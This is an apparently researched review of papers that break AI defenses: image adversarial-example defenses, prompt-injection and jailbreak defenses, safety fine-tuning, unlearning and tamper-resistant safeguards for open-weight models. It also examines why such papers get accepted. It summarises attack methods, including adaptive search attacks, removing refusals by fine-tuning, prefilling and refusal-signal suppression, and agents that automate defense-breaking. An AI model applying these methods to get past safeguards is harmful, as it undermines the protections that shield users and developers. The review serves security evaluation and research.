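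They wrote the paper as a tutorial. For each defense, they describe how it works, their first guesses about its weakness, the experiments that tested those guesses and the final attack. Earlier attack papers had mostly shown only the attack that worked, and the team suspected that this was partly why inventors kept reusing old adaptive attacks without adapting them to the new defense. They found that complicated defenses often depend on one or two components, so an attacker can concentrate on those. Inventors also often chose a loss for their attacks that was a poor measure of success, so even an input with the highest possible loss might not have fooled the model.

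The team chose thirteen defenses that each illustrated a different idea, and reported on all of them. They were not a complete set from one conference, as the nine from ICLR were, so the failure of all thirteen can't be used as a failure rate for the field.

### What the NeurIPS reviewers objected to

NeurIPS accepted the paper, but not easily. One published review called its significance hard to judge because earlier work had already shown that defenses fail against stronger attacks. The same reviewer complained that existing techniques had broken most of the thirteen defenses, so "the technical part is not novel." Tramèr and colleagues had themselves argued that the tools for testing defenses already existed and that the people proposing defenses were using them badly.

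This reviewer also suggested dropping some of the defenses to leave room for a full analysis of the interesting ones. Thirteen case studies don't fit in a conference paper, and most of the detail was in the supplementary material, though such breadth may impress reviewers.

Another reviewer, who claimed a long publication record in security, thought the paper important because it exposed the low quality of the defense papers that conferences accept, but wanted a more exact account of what each attacker could see and do. The NeurIPS meta-review calls the original reviews mixed, praises the authors' reply and recommends acceptance for a paper that "has its value although being not perfect." The lack of a new attack therefore didn't prevent acceptance, although the meta-review doesn't specify which argument persuaded the reviewers.

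Two of the reviewers asked for a comparison with AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein had presented at ICML that year. AutoAttack runs several different attacks that need no tuning, so it avoids common mistakes such as a badly chosen step size. Croce and Hein tested it on a range of existing defenses, but their contribution was a general tool. After reading the reply from Tramèr and colleagues, one reviewer accepted that tailored attacks beat AutoAttack in many cases.

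A third option is to refute a whole class of defenses. At NeurIPS 2022, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues used experiments and theory to argue that randomly transforming the input is a flawed defense. They found that most defenses of this kind have too little randomness to withstand even projected gradient descent.

### Two teams that broke one defense

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defense from 2024, looked promising. It classifies randomly altered copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions from several layers of the network. When an attacker alters a blank image, without limit, to make the model classify it as a cat, the result has cat-like features. Researchers had previously seen this in models that really were robust.

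In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues broke the defense using only known techniques. The table gives the defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after they added each technique.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 rounds | 54.0% |
| The same, designed on a copy of the model with a simpler way of combining answers | 32.6% |
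| The same, averaged over the defense's randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more rounds, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

They also checked the original evaluation with a test from earlier work. The tester alters the model so that every image must have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the inventors' attack. A good enough attack should always find one, but this attack succeeded only 60% of the time. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* appears to have introduced the test. ML Anthology, a catalog of machine learning papers, lists the paper under NeurIPS 2022, so a general way to catch weak evaluations could be published in the main track.

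Zhang and colleagues described their work as a "short note" and remarked that breaking a defense no longer seems to require new research ideas.

The first version of the note was wrong. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel, ten stages could change a pixel by up to 80/255. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's inventors, found the bug. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), he reported changes as large as 160/255, 20 times the limit, and argued that the defense keeps some robustness against attacks that stay within the limit.

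Zhang and colleagues fixed the bug and thanked Fort, whose claim about the defense's robustness turned out to be partly right. Its corrected accuracy on CIFAR-10 is barely above the 10% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-100, it is about 14%, well above the 1% expected from guessing among 100 categories but far below the 48% in the original evaluation. Since then, the team has saved its adversarial images and checked them with a separate program, which reviewers of attack papers could reasonably ask for.

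The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a leading computer security conference, accepted a defense called Sabre for 2024. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, pointed out that the Sabre paper reported an impossible result, over 60% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST against an attacker who may change every pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an attacker can turn every image into the same solid gray, because no pixel is more than 0.5 from the middle of the scale. The classifier must then give the same answer for all ten digits and can be right only about 10% of the time.

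The paper also reported 94% accuracy under attack and 83% without one. The inventors replied that their defense removes noise, which makes the model more accurate. Carlini answered that leaving the image alone would then be a stronger attack than the ones the inventors had used.

The evaluation code contained a bug, and changing one line reduced the accuracy to 0%. The inventors responded with new code that included a component missing from their paper. They said this component was not fundamental to the method and that they had left it out for lack of space. Carlini objected that if the defense needed the component, the paper should have described it, and if it didn't, the defense was already broken.

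Carlini also broke the second version by changing one line. Athalye and colleagues had recommended this kind of retest in 2018, because an attack designed for an old version may miss what is new. The inventors said they had another fix. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks and asked the conference's program chairs for help, but did not get the details. He then published the post and an attack paper, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024). Three weeks later the inventors released a third version, which Carlini disabled by removing one line. Anyone who attacks a single defense may have to break it several times, and a reviewer would find little new in the later breaks.

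### Twelve defenses for language models

Researchers who protect chatbots worry about two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model do something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injections. The defenses' developers had mostly tested them with fixed lists of old attacks or with automatic attacks not adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues considered this testing worse than the evaluations of image defenses a decade earlier.

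Their attacks repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes some text, scores how close it came to working, selects the best attempts and uses them to guide the next ones. In the search version, a language model rewrites earlier attempts, a second model scores the results from 1 to 10, and the attack may query the target up to 800 times. In the reinforcement learning version, the attacking model learns from its scores. The team also used a gradient attack on one defense. For each defense, it picked the approach that seemed most likely to succeed.

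| Defense | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimization | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
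| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the MELON figure is for Meta's Llama 3.3. The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy at the attacker's substituted task. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The MetaSecAlign paper, for example, had reported 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents handle tasks such as email and travel bookings.

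Several of these defenses had passed review at prominent venues: Circuit Breakers at NeurIPS, MELON at ICML, PIGuard at ACL and Data Sentinel at S&P. One of the attackers, Sander Schulhoff, helped break Prompt Sandwiching, a defense he had recommended in the guide that the paper cites.

The results depend on the model as well as the defense. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. With no added defense, the search succeeded in 75% of cases. Spotlighting lowered this to 47% and PIGuard to 49%, while PromptGuard made no difference. Nasr and colleagues believed that a larger budget would raise these figures, but didn't test this. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

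The paper did not test one promising family of defenses, which decide on a plan of action before reading any outside text. Attacks on these defenses would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, because instructions hidden in the text cannot change a plan that already exists. Such defenses suit only some tasks, but without testing them, the paper doesn't show that every approach fails.

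The team also held a contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text for an agent to read, watched its reasoning and actions, and revised their attempts. They did not know whether a defense was running. Successful attacks earned points, minus a deduction for length, so contestants had a reason to keep improving an attack that already worked.

Contestants beat every challenge, including the 29 scenarios that the search attack also tried. The search succeeded in 69% of those. This comparison favors the contestants, because hundreds of them could attempt a scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

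Most individual attempts failed. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defense and 0.4% worked against MELON. That reduction is useful if an attacker gets only one try. Nasr and colleagues count a defense as broken once any adaptive attack succeeds, which is the usual standard in security and makes sense when attackers can keep trying.

Nasr and colleagues state that they are not "proposing a fundamentally new attack," and that existing ideas are enough when attackers apply them carefully. They presented the work at USENIX Security 2026, another leading security conference. As with the NeurIPS paper on thirteen defenses, reviewers accepted work that had no new kind of attack but covered many defenses and made a point about how to test them.

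### AI systems that attack defenses

AI systems might be able to break defenses if doing so mostly requires applying known techniques carefully. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this by giving an agent the paper and code for an image defense and requiring it to produce adversarial examples that defeat the defense.

The team started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that described suitable defenses with public code. After a few hours of work on each, it could get only 46 running. Most failures came from outdated software or missing instructions, so they don't imply that the papers were wrong. But a critic who wants to test a published defense faces the same problems and may spend days fixing the code before the first attack.

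The final benchmark has 51 versions of real defenses, plus 24 rewritten as clean exercises for a course on the subject. In the ICML version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues report that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defenses. Untidy research code seems to have been a large part of the difficulty. Models improved quickly, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 breaking 13% of the real defenses and the newer Claude Opus 4 breaking 30%, according to the published abstract. Both models are well over a year old, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. ICML selected the paper for an oral presentation.

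The agents in *Claudini* (2026) design attack algorithms instead of individual attacks. Each algorithm looks for a short string that makes a language model produce some chosen text *t*₁, …, *tₙ*, and it tries to lower the loss

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*tᵢ* | everything before *tᵢ*).

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 to the two words of a target, the loss is −log 0.5 − log 0.25 ≈ 2.08. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the target approaches 1. Agents received 33 existing attacks, proposed a variation, ran it within a fixed computing budget and used the result to plan the next variation.

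The best algorithm in *Claudini* succeeded every time against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, while the best earlier method, after careful tuning, succeeded 82% of the time. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning old attacks. When one agent started with only a single old attack, its best loss on a practice task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full collection. The paper's title and abstract nevertheless present new algorithms and a state-of-the-art result, which is a familiar kind of contribution. *Claudini* is listed on ICML's 2026 website, but the listing doesn't specify whether it was in the main track or a workshop.

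Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated." *Claudini* instead recommends this kind of automated research as the minimum test for new defenses. If researchers who propose defenses adopt it, routine breaks will take less work to produce and will presumably be harder to publish.

Other work from 2026 reports more mixed results for defenses. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defense that relied on the model's own judgment eventually failed, the strongest after 247 to 277 rounds of attack, but a filter on the output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Like the 2018 paper, that paper shows readers which defenses held up as well as which failed. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that the most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker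 had 150 queries and 66% at the full budget, so how robust a defense looks can depend heavily on when the evaluators stop.

### Why weak defenses keep passing review

Carlini helped break the thirteen defenses and then, in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), gave three reasons why conferences kept accepting bad defenses. The first is that testing a defense properly is hard, especially for people who have not learned to think like attackers.

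The second is a shortage of qualified reviewers. Carlini estimated that each recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS received between 50 and 100 defense papers. Suppose a conference receives 75, each paper has four reviewers, and one reviewer in four can judge an attack evaluation. The chance that a paper gets no such reviewer is 0.75⁴, or about 32%, so roughly 24 of the 75 would have no qualified reviewer. Even an expert mostly reads the paper and is unlikely to have time to build a new attack.

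Third, inventors have little reason to attack their own defenses seriously. Suppose a strong attack would break nine new defenses in ten. Someone who runs only the standard tests submits a paper with perhaps a 25% chance of acceptance. Someone who first spends two months on a strong attack has a 10% chance of still having a defense to submit, so at most a 10% chance of publishing it. Time is limited, and the most an inventor can discover through a thorough attack is a failure that, in Carlini's words, "wouldn't be publishable." Carlini didn't accuse anyone of planning a bad evaluation.

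Researchers whose own defense fails can now submit the result under NeurIPS's Negative Results label, but after so many broken defenses, another failure would hardly surprise reviewers. Researchers could also report a narrower success, such as a defense that works against attackers with limited access. Carlini thought reviewers tended to reject these papers too, because they wanted high accuracy against every kind of attacker.

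Static tests make the problem worse because their results look convincing. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li listed on ICML's 2026 website, lets an AI attacker change its approach from round to round. The attacker succeeded on its first attempt 0% to 1% of the time, so a reviewer who saw only that number would think the defenders were nearly perfect.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares static and adaptive attacks across a range of defenses. On one small model, the average success rate of the strongest attack rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when the attacker could adapt. On another model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The paper also proposes a defense, so its authors had an interest in showing that the others were weak, though the direction of the result agrees with what Nasr and colleagues found.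 Presenting the failures as motivation for a new method also lets researchers publish them without relying on reviewers to value failures for their own sake.

AutoAttack was designed to remedy weak evaluations, but because it is a static test, it can miss weaknesses that a tailored attack finds. Zhang and colleagues found that AutoAttack fooled the defense Ensemble Everything Everywhere on about 52% of CIFAR-100 images, while their tailored attack fooled it on more than 85%.

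The Sabre case is harder to excuse, because a reviewer could have spotted the gray-image problem without running any code. Carlini found a similar problem in a defense that S&P had accepted the year before. The paper reported results for changes of up to 2.5 per pixel, although pixel values range only from 0 to 1. In the 2024 post, Carlini sympathized with volunteer reviewers but concluded that these ones had been either unable to review the papers correctly or too busy to do so. By then Carlini had broken over 30 published defenses.

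### What a single break is worth

In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues write that academics typically don't regard breaking a single defense as a "research contribution," and that published attack papers tend to find new failure modes affecting many defenses. They have plenty of experience but give no acceptance figures. The papers in this table mostly fit their description.

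| Paper | What it broke | What else it offered | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Ten detectors | Evidence that attackers can fool a classifier and its detector together | Security workshop |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Thirteen defenses | A guide to adaptive attacks | NeurIPS |
| Croce and Hein, 2020 | Various defenses | An automatic test | ICML |
| Gao and colleagues | A class of random defenses | A theoretical explanation | NeurIPS |
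| Nasr and colleagues | Twelve defenses | A general attack procedure and a human contest | USENIX Security |
| Zhang and colleagues | One defense | Advice on evaluation | Posted online |
| *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* | Three versions of one defense | A diagnosis of its bugs | Posted online |

Neither of the two papers that broke a single defense is known to have appeared at a conference. This is weak evidence that reviewers dismiss such papers, because there is no record that either was submitted. Zhang and colleagues wrote a short note, and Carlini wanted to correct the record before the conference met. Researchers who expect reviewers to dismiss a break of a single defense may never submit one, which leaves that expectation untested.

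Carlini's other publications are further evidence of this. ML Anthology lists 47 of them, including attack papers at ICLR in 2022 and 2025, and none has a title about defeating one named defense. The 2025 paper, for example, argues that adversarial perturbations in general cannot reliably protect artists from generative AI. The catalog leaves out the main security conferences, and a paper with a broad title can report a narrow experiment, so a counterexample may still exist.

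Breaking many defenses is not enough by itself to get a paper into a main track. The paper that broke ten detectors appeared at a workshop. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Qiusi Zhan and colleagues broke eight defenses against prompt injection in 2025, each with a success rate above 50%, and their paper appeared in Findings, the second tier of the NLP conference NAACL. AutoAttack, which offered a general tool, and the paper by Gao and colleagues, which offered an explanation, both appeared in main tracks. The number of broken defenses probably matters mostly as evidence that the lesson is general.

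Attacks are a normal part of security research, but a paper that breaks a single defense may not fare better at a security conference. Carlini remarked that breaking a defense in security usually takes an interesting new attack, and the one-line changes that defeated Sabre were not interesting in that sense. USENIX Security accepted the twelve-defense paper, which suggests that its reviewers don't need a new attack when the evidence is broad, but one acceptance can't show whether they are more willing to accept such papers than reviewers at NeurIPS or ICML. Security reviewers also don't seem to be reliably better at catching weak defenses, since S&P accepted Sabre.

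In a 2024 post, Carlini wondered why dozens of people weren't competing to break the defenses that top conferences accept, when hundreds are capable of it. To encourage them, he promised dinner to the first person to break the next flawed defense against adversarial examples that a leading security conference accepts. He excluded machine learning conferences because they accept too many such defenses.

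## Papers showing that safety training, unlearning and safeguards fail

Many of the defenses that researchers have broken are additions to a finished model, such as input filters. Developers also try to make language models themselves safe, and other papers show how these efforts fail. Several of these papers became talks at NeurIPS or ICLR, and one won an ICLR award.

The most familiar claim these papers test is that training makes a chatbot refuse harmful requests. During pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and gains most of its knowledge, including some that could help a criminal. Safety training then uses example refusals, or people's preferences between answers, to teach the model when to decline, but the dangerous knowledge stays in its parameters.

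Unlearning is an attempt to remove harmful knowledge from a model. A developer might adjust the model until it does no better than guessing on questions about making weapons, so that an attacker who gets past its refusals finds nothing useful. Retraining from scratch without the relevant text would be more reliable, but it usually costs far too much.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) to remove its refusals. Some researchers therefore design stronger safeguards, meant to survive further training.

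### Why models stop refusing

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can word a request so that following the instructions conflicts with refusing. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form that it never learned to refuse.

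Wei and colleagues used these explanations to design new attacks, which succeeded on every prompt in a collection of unsafe requests from the developers' own tests and outperformed existing jailbreaks. NeurIPS selected the paper for an oral presentation. Wei and colleagues argued that a model's safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as its other abilities, and that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, but they did not offer a fix.

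Later that year, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that further training easily removes refusals. Meta had released its Llama models, and OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data. The attack needed only 10 to 100 examples, according to the team's project page. The paper also reports that users can weaken a model's safety without intending to.

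ICLR made this paper an oral in 2024. In an early response, *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, the AI newsletter Interconnects praised the paper's thoroughness and the release of its analysis methods as a benchmark. Its writer was surprised that training examples written to get past content filters, which taught the model to put obedience first, did about as much damage as openly harmful ones. The paper discusses possible mitigations, but its main contribution is showing that safety training can be undone.

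In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-Tuning?*, Samyak Jain and colleagues (2024) looked inside models to find out why safety training fails. The training made the models process safe and unsafe inputs differently, so the two formed separate clusters in the models' internal activity. Jailbreaks fell closer to the safe cluster, and the models treated them more like safe inputs. NeurIPS accepted this paper too.

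### Safety that is only a few tokens deep

Language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on everything before it, so an answer that opens with a refusal will usually continue as one. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few tokens of its answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training largely works this way.

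One way to see the effect is to compare a model before and after safety training at each position in an answer. If *Q*(*w*) is the probability of token *w* before the training and *P*(*w*) the probability after it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the training changed that position:

*D* = Σ *P*(*w*) ln [*P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*)].

To take invented numbers, suppose the model chooses between one token that refuses and one that complies. At the first position, safety training raises the chance of refusing from 10% to 95%:

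*D* = 0.95 ln(0.95 / 0.10) + 0.05 ln(0.05 / 0.90) ≈ 2.0.

Now suppose the model has already written twenty tokens of a harmful answer, and safety training has raised the chance of refusing at that point only from 2% to 4%:

*D* = 0.04 ln(0.04 / 0.02) + 0.96 ln(0.96 / 0.98) ≈ 0.008.

The training has changed the first position about 250 times as much as the later one, so an attacker who can get the model to start a harmful answer will meet little resistance.

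The same weakness helps explain why fine-tuning is so effective, since an attacker needs to undo only the changes to the opening tokens. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, who worked on both Qi papers, says the team first identified individual attacks and could then look for what they had in common.

The paper proposes two fixes. One extends safety training beyond the first few tokens, which made models more robust against some common attacks. The other limits how much fine-tuning can change the opening tokens. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could impose this limit, but someone who has downloaded the parameters could leave it out. Mittal called deeper alignment necessary but not sufficient.

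The first repair also tests the diagnosis. If refusals fail because training changes too few tokens, changing more of them should help, and it did. Such a repair gives reviewers both a usable method and evidence for the diagnosis.

Four reviewers gave the paper 10, 8, 10 and 10 on ICLR's ten-point scale, apparently the highest average of any submission that year. ICLR selected it as one of 213 orals from 11,672 submissions, by Paper Copilot's count (*ICLR 2025 Venue Overview*), and as one of three Outstanding Papers. According to ICLR's award announcement (2025), the committee started with 36 papers that had exceptional scores or an area chair's recommendation, then ranked the finalists on factors such as theoretical insight, practical impact, writing and experimental rigor. The factors it lists don't include proposing a fix, though a fix could count toward practical impact.

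Other researchers have since measured depth and tried to improve it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a new training method with direct preference optimization, a standard way to train a model on preferences between answers. The new method raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of an answer from 3.3 to 9.0.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025, accepted at ICLR 2026) found that models still refused reliably at the start of a reply but lost this protection once a harmful answer was under way. But when the researchers interrupted such an answer with the markers that normally open a model's turn, the model's internal activity at those markers clearly distinguished harmful from harmless text. Their fix uses this signal without retraining the model.

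However, the original account may be too narrow. According to *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety* (2026), a short insertion at any point in an answer can change how safely the model continues, and the opening tokens are only a special case. Qi, Panda and colleagues had acknowledged that safety might be deep or shallow in ways other than token position.

### Knowledge that comes back after unlearning

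It is harder to show that unlearning has failed than that a model has stopped refusing. If a critic trains the model on the deleted facts and the model then recites them, it may have learned them again. A better test uses training data that doesn't contain those facts. If the model then recites them, they were probably still in its parameters.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) reversed the effects of unlearning with small sets of data, some only loosely related to the supposedly unlearned material. ICLR accepted the paper. ICML's website lists an earlier version from 2024, presumably from a workshop. In that version, they tested the attack on three popular unlearning benchmarks and ended with guidelines for later work.

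In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues ran a cleaner test on image classifiers. After unlearning, the models' accuracy on the "forgotten" pictures was about 50%. It rose to nearly 100% after the team trained the models further on pictures the models were meant to remember. A classifier can often label pictures it has never seen, so the right comparison is a model trained from scratch without the forgotten pictures. That model's accuracy on them stayed at about 50%, so the unlearned models had kept information about those particular pictures.

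Another use of unlearning is to remove the effects of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) stated their negative result in the title of *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, which ICLR accepted. They concluded that the unlearning methods were not ready for use and offered only limited benefit over retraining, and they called for a wider range of evaluations.

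Suspicious reviewers can improve papers like these. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a study submitted to ICLR in which a team tried to recover unlearned information from four datasets. One dataset consisted of invented names and birthdays, and a reviewer helped the team discover that some names appeared twice with different birthdays. After the team fixed this, it could no longer recover the deleted birthdays, so unlearning seemed to have worked.

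The results for the other three datasets did not change. Those datasets tested facts the model had learned in pretraining, while the birthdays came from later fine-tuning. The reviewer's objection thus led to a narrower finding of failure, and to evidence that recently added facts may be easier to remove. Reviewers in the psychology and medicine experiments also found more errors in papers with unwelcome results, and in this case the extra scrutiny was clearly useful.

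Researchers have since proposed repairs. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for parameters that can change slightly with little effect on performance. A small amount of further training should then do less to undo the unlearning.

### Safeguards on open-weight models

At ICLR 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented TAR, which prepares a model for attack by attacking it during training. The training software simulates harmful fine-tuning, measures how harmful the model has become, and then adjusts the original parameters *θ* so that the attack achieves less:

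minimize over *θ* the average of *L*(attack(*θ*)),

where *L* measures harmfulness and the average is over several simulated attacks. The team reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), led by Xiangyu Qi, questioned such results and was accepted as a poster at the same conference. It uses case studies to show how easily an evaluation can make a safeguard look more durable than it is, and advises researchers to limit their claims to the specific kinds of attacker they have tested rigorously. The two teams seem to have been on good terms, since Tamirisa and colleagues thank Qi, Carlini and other members of Qi's team for useful discussions.

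The two acceptances are consistent, because Tamirisa and colleagues claimed robustness only under the tests they considered, and the second paper argued that such tests leave out too much. Developers of these safeguards often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but by 2025 outside testers had found that the best ones withstood only several hundred.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found a way around the training question altogether. They tested TAR and SEAM, a safeguard designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let *h* be the gradient of the loss on harmful tasks and *b* the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. An attacker who takes a small step of size *η* to improve at harmful tasks changes the loss on ordinary tasks by about

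−*η* (*h* · *b*) = −*η* |*h*| |*b*| cos *φ*,

where *φ* is the angle between the gradients. SEAM trains the model so that they point in roughly opposite directions. The cosine is then negative, the change is positive, and the model gets worse at everything else as it gets better at causing harm.

This protection takes effect only if the attacker trains the model. Kuo and colleagues used two known attacks that need no training. One starts the model's reply with a few agreeable words, and the other suppresses an internal signal linked to refusal. The table gives attack success rates on three collections of harmful requests for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

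| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Agreeable opening | Refusal signal suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None added | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | None added | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | None added | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
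| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

A careful reviewer would look closely at the last column, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of that attack and counted a request as a success if any variant worked. A single variant, chosen in advance using separate requests, still succeeded against SEAM on 58% of the BeaverTails requests and 84% of the AdvBench requests. Against TAR it succeeded on only 6% of the BeaverTails requests, compared with 5% for no attack.

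The TAR figures are also inconsistent. The main comparison gives 33% on HarmBench for the full set of variants, but a later analysis of the same attack gives 77%. The case against TAR therefore needs to be rechecked, although the case against SEAM is strong.

The team also examined the internal activity of a model it had attacked. During successful attacks, the activity moved toward the pattern for harmless requests, much as Samyak Jain and colleagues would predict. But for several requests the activity moved the same way and the model still refused, so this shift can't fully explain why the attacks work.

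Kuo and colleagues report that including the refusal-signal attack in safety training lowers attack success rates by 10% to 20%. Even at the top of that range, a success rate of 96% would fall only to about 76%. This repair can reduce the problem, but few developers would rely on it alone.

*One Step to the Side* (2026), also posted online that May, more closely resembles the obfuscated-gradients paper. It surveys 15 defenses against malicious fine-tuning and argues that they all hide the path to harmful behavior or misdirect the attacker without removing the behavior. A single adaptive attack, with some common components, broke defenses of every type in the survey. The abstract presents this attack as a test for future defenses and proposes no new defense.

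### Whether reviewers expect a repair

NeurIPS now tells reviewers that a Negative Results paper doesn't need to fix the problem it reports. Reviewers could still prefer papers that do, but the decisions on the papers in this section suggest that a fix is optional and that a good explanation may matter more.

| Paper | What it offers besides the failure | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Jailbroken* | Two explanations and a principle for future safeguards | NeurIPS 2023 oral |
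| Qi, Zeng and colleagues | A benchmark and a discussion of mitigations | ICLR 2024 oral |
| Qi, Panda and colleagues | One explanation for several attacks, and two tested repairs | ICLR 2025 oral and Outstanding Paper |
| *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* | Advice on evaluation | ICLR 2025 poster |
| Hu and colleagues | Evidence that unlearning hides knowledge | Accepted at ICLR 2025 |
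| Pawelczyk and colleagues | A call for wider evaluation | Accepted at ICLR 2025 |
| *Any-Depth Alignment* | An explanation and a repair | Accepted at ICLR 2026 |

The two Qi papers at ICLR 2025 share a lead author and a general subject. The one with a unifying explanation and repairs won an award. The one with case studies and advice became a poster, which was the usual outcome, since 84% of the papers ICLR accepted that year were posters. This comparison can't separate the value of the repairs from the value of the explanation. *Jailbroken* had an explanation but no tested repair and became an oral, which is weak evidence that reviewers value an explanation on its own.

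The table includes only accepted papers, so it can't show how often reviewers reject a paper for not offering a fix. ICLR rejected 4,911 submissions in 2025, and authors withdrew another 2,993. A fair test would compare the rejected and withdrawn papers about failed safety methods with the accepted ones, and count how often reviewers complained that a paper offered no fix.

Adding a repair is also risky, because reviewers can judge it as they would any new defense and ask for baselines, more models and an adaptive attack. A weak repair can distract them from a strong demonstration. A repair probably helps most when it tests the paper's explanation, as the deeper safety training did, and less when authors add it at the end to offer something positive.

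### Failures that go out of date

A common objection to this work is that it describes particular models, which developers soon replace. Someone choosing a chatbot in late 2026 doesn't need to know how GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved in 2023. Qi, Zeng and colleagues anticipated this problem. They showed their results to OpenAI before publication, and they warn on their project page that OpenAI might make changes that would stop others from reproducing the attacks. They thought this was acceptable if it made models safer.

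The usual reply is that the model is only an example and the mechanism will still apply to later models. *Jailbroken* supports this fairly well. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to make its two explanations more precise. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for one of them, mismatched generalization, from combinations of techniques that safeguards can stop individually. But the 2025 paper still calls the explanations a hypothesis and says that researchers don't understand the failures well enough.

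Replications on other models are better evidence. One team tested Llama 2 on one benchmark and found that compressing a model after unlearning, as people often do to run it on cheaper hardware, brought back a substantial part of the deleted knowledge. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, a LessWrong post, reports the same effect in Llama 3.1 on a different benchmark and also tests a second kind of compression.

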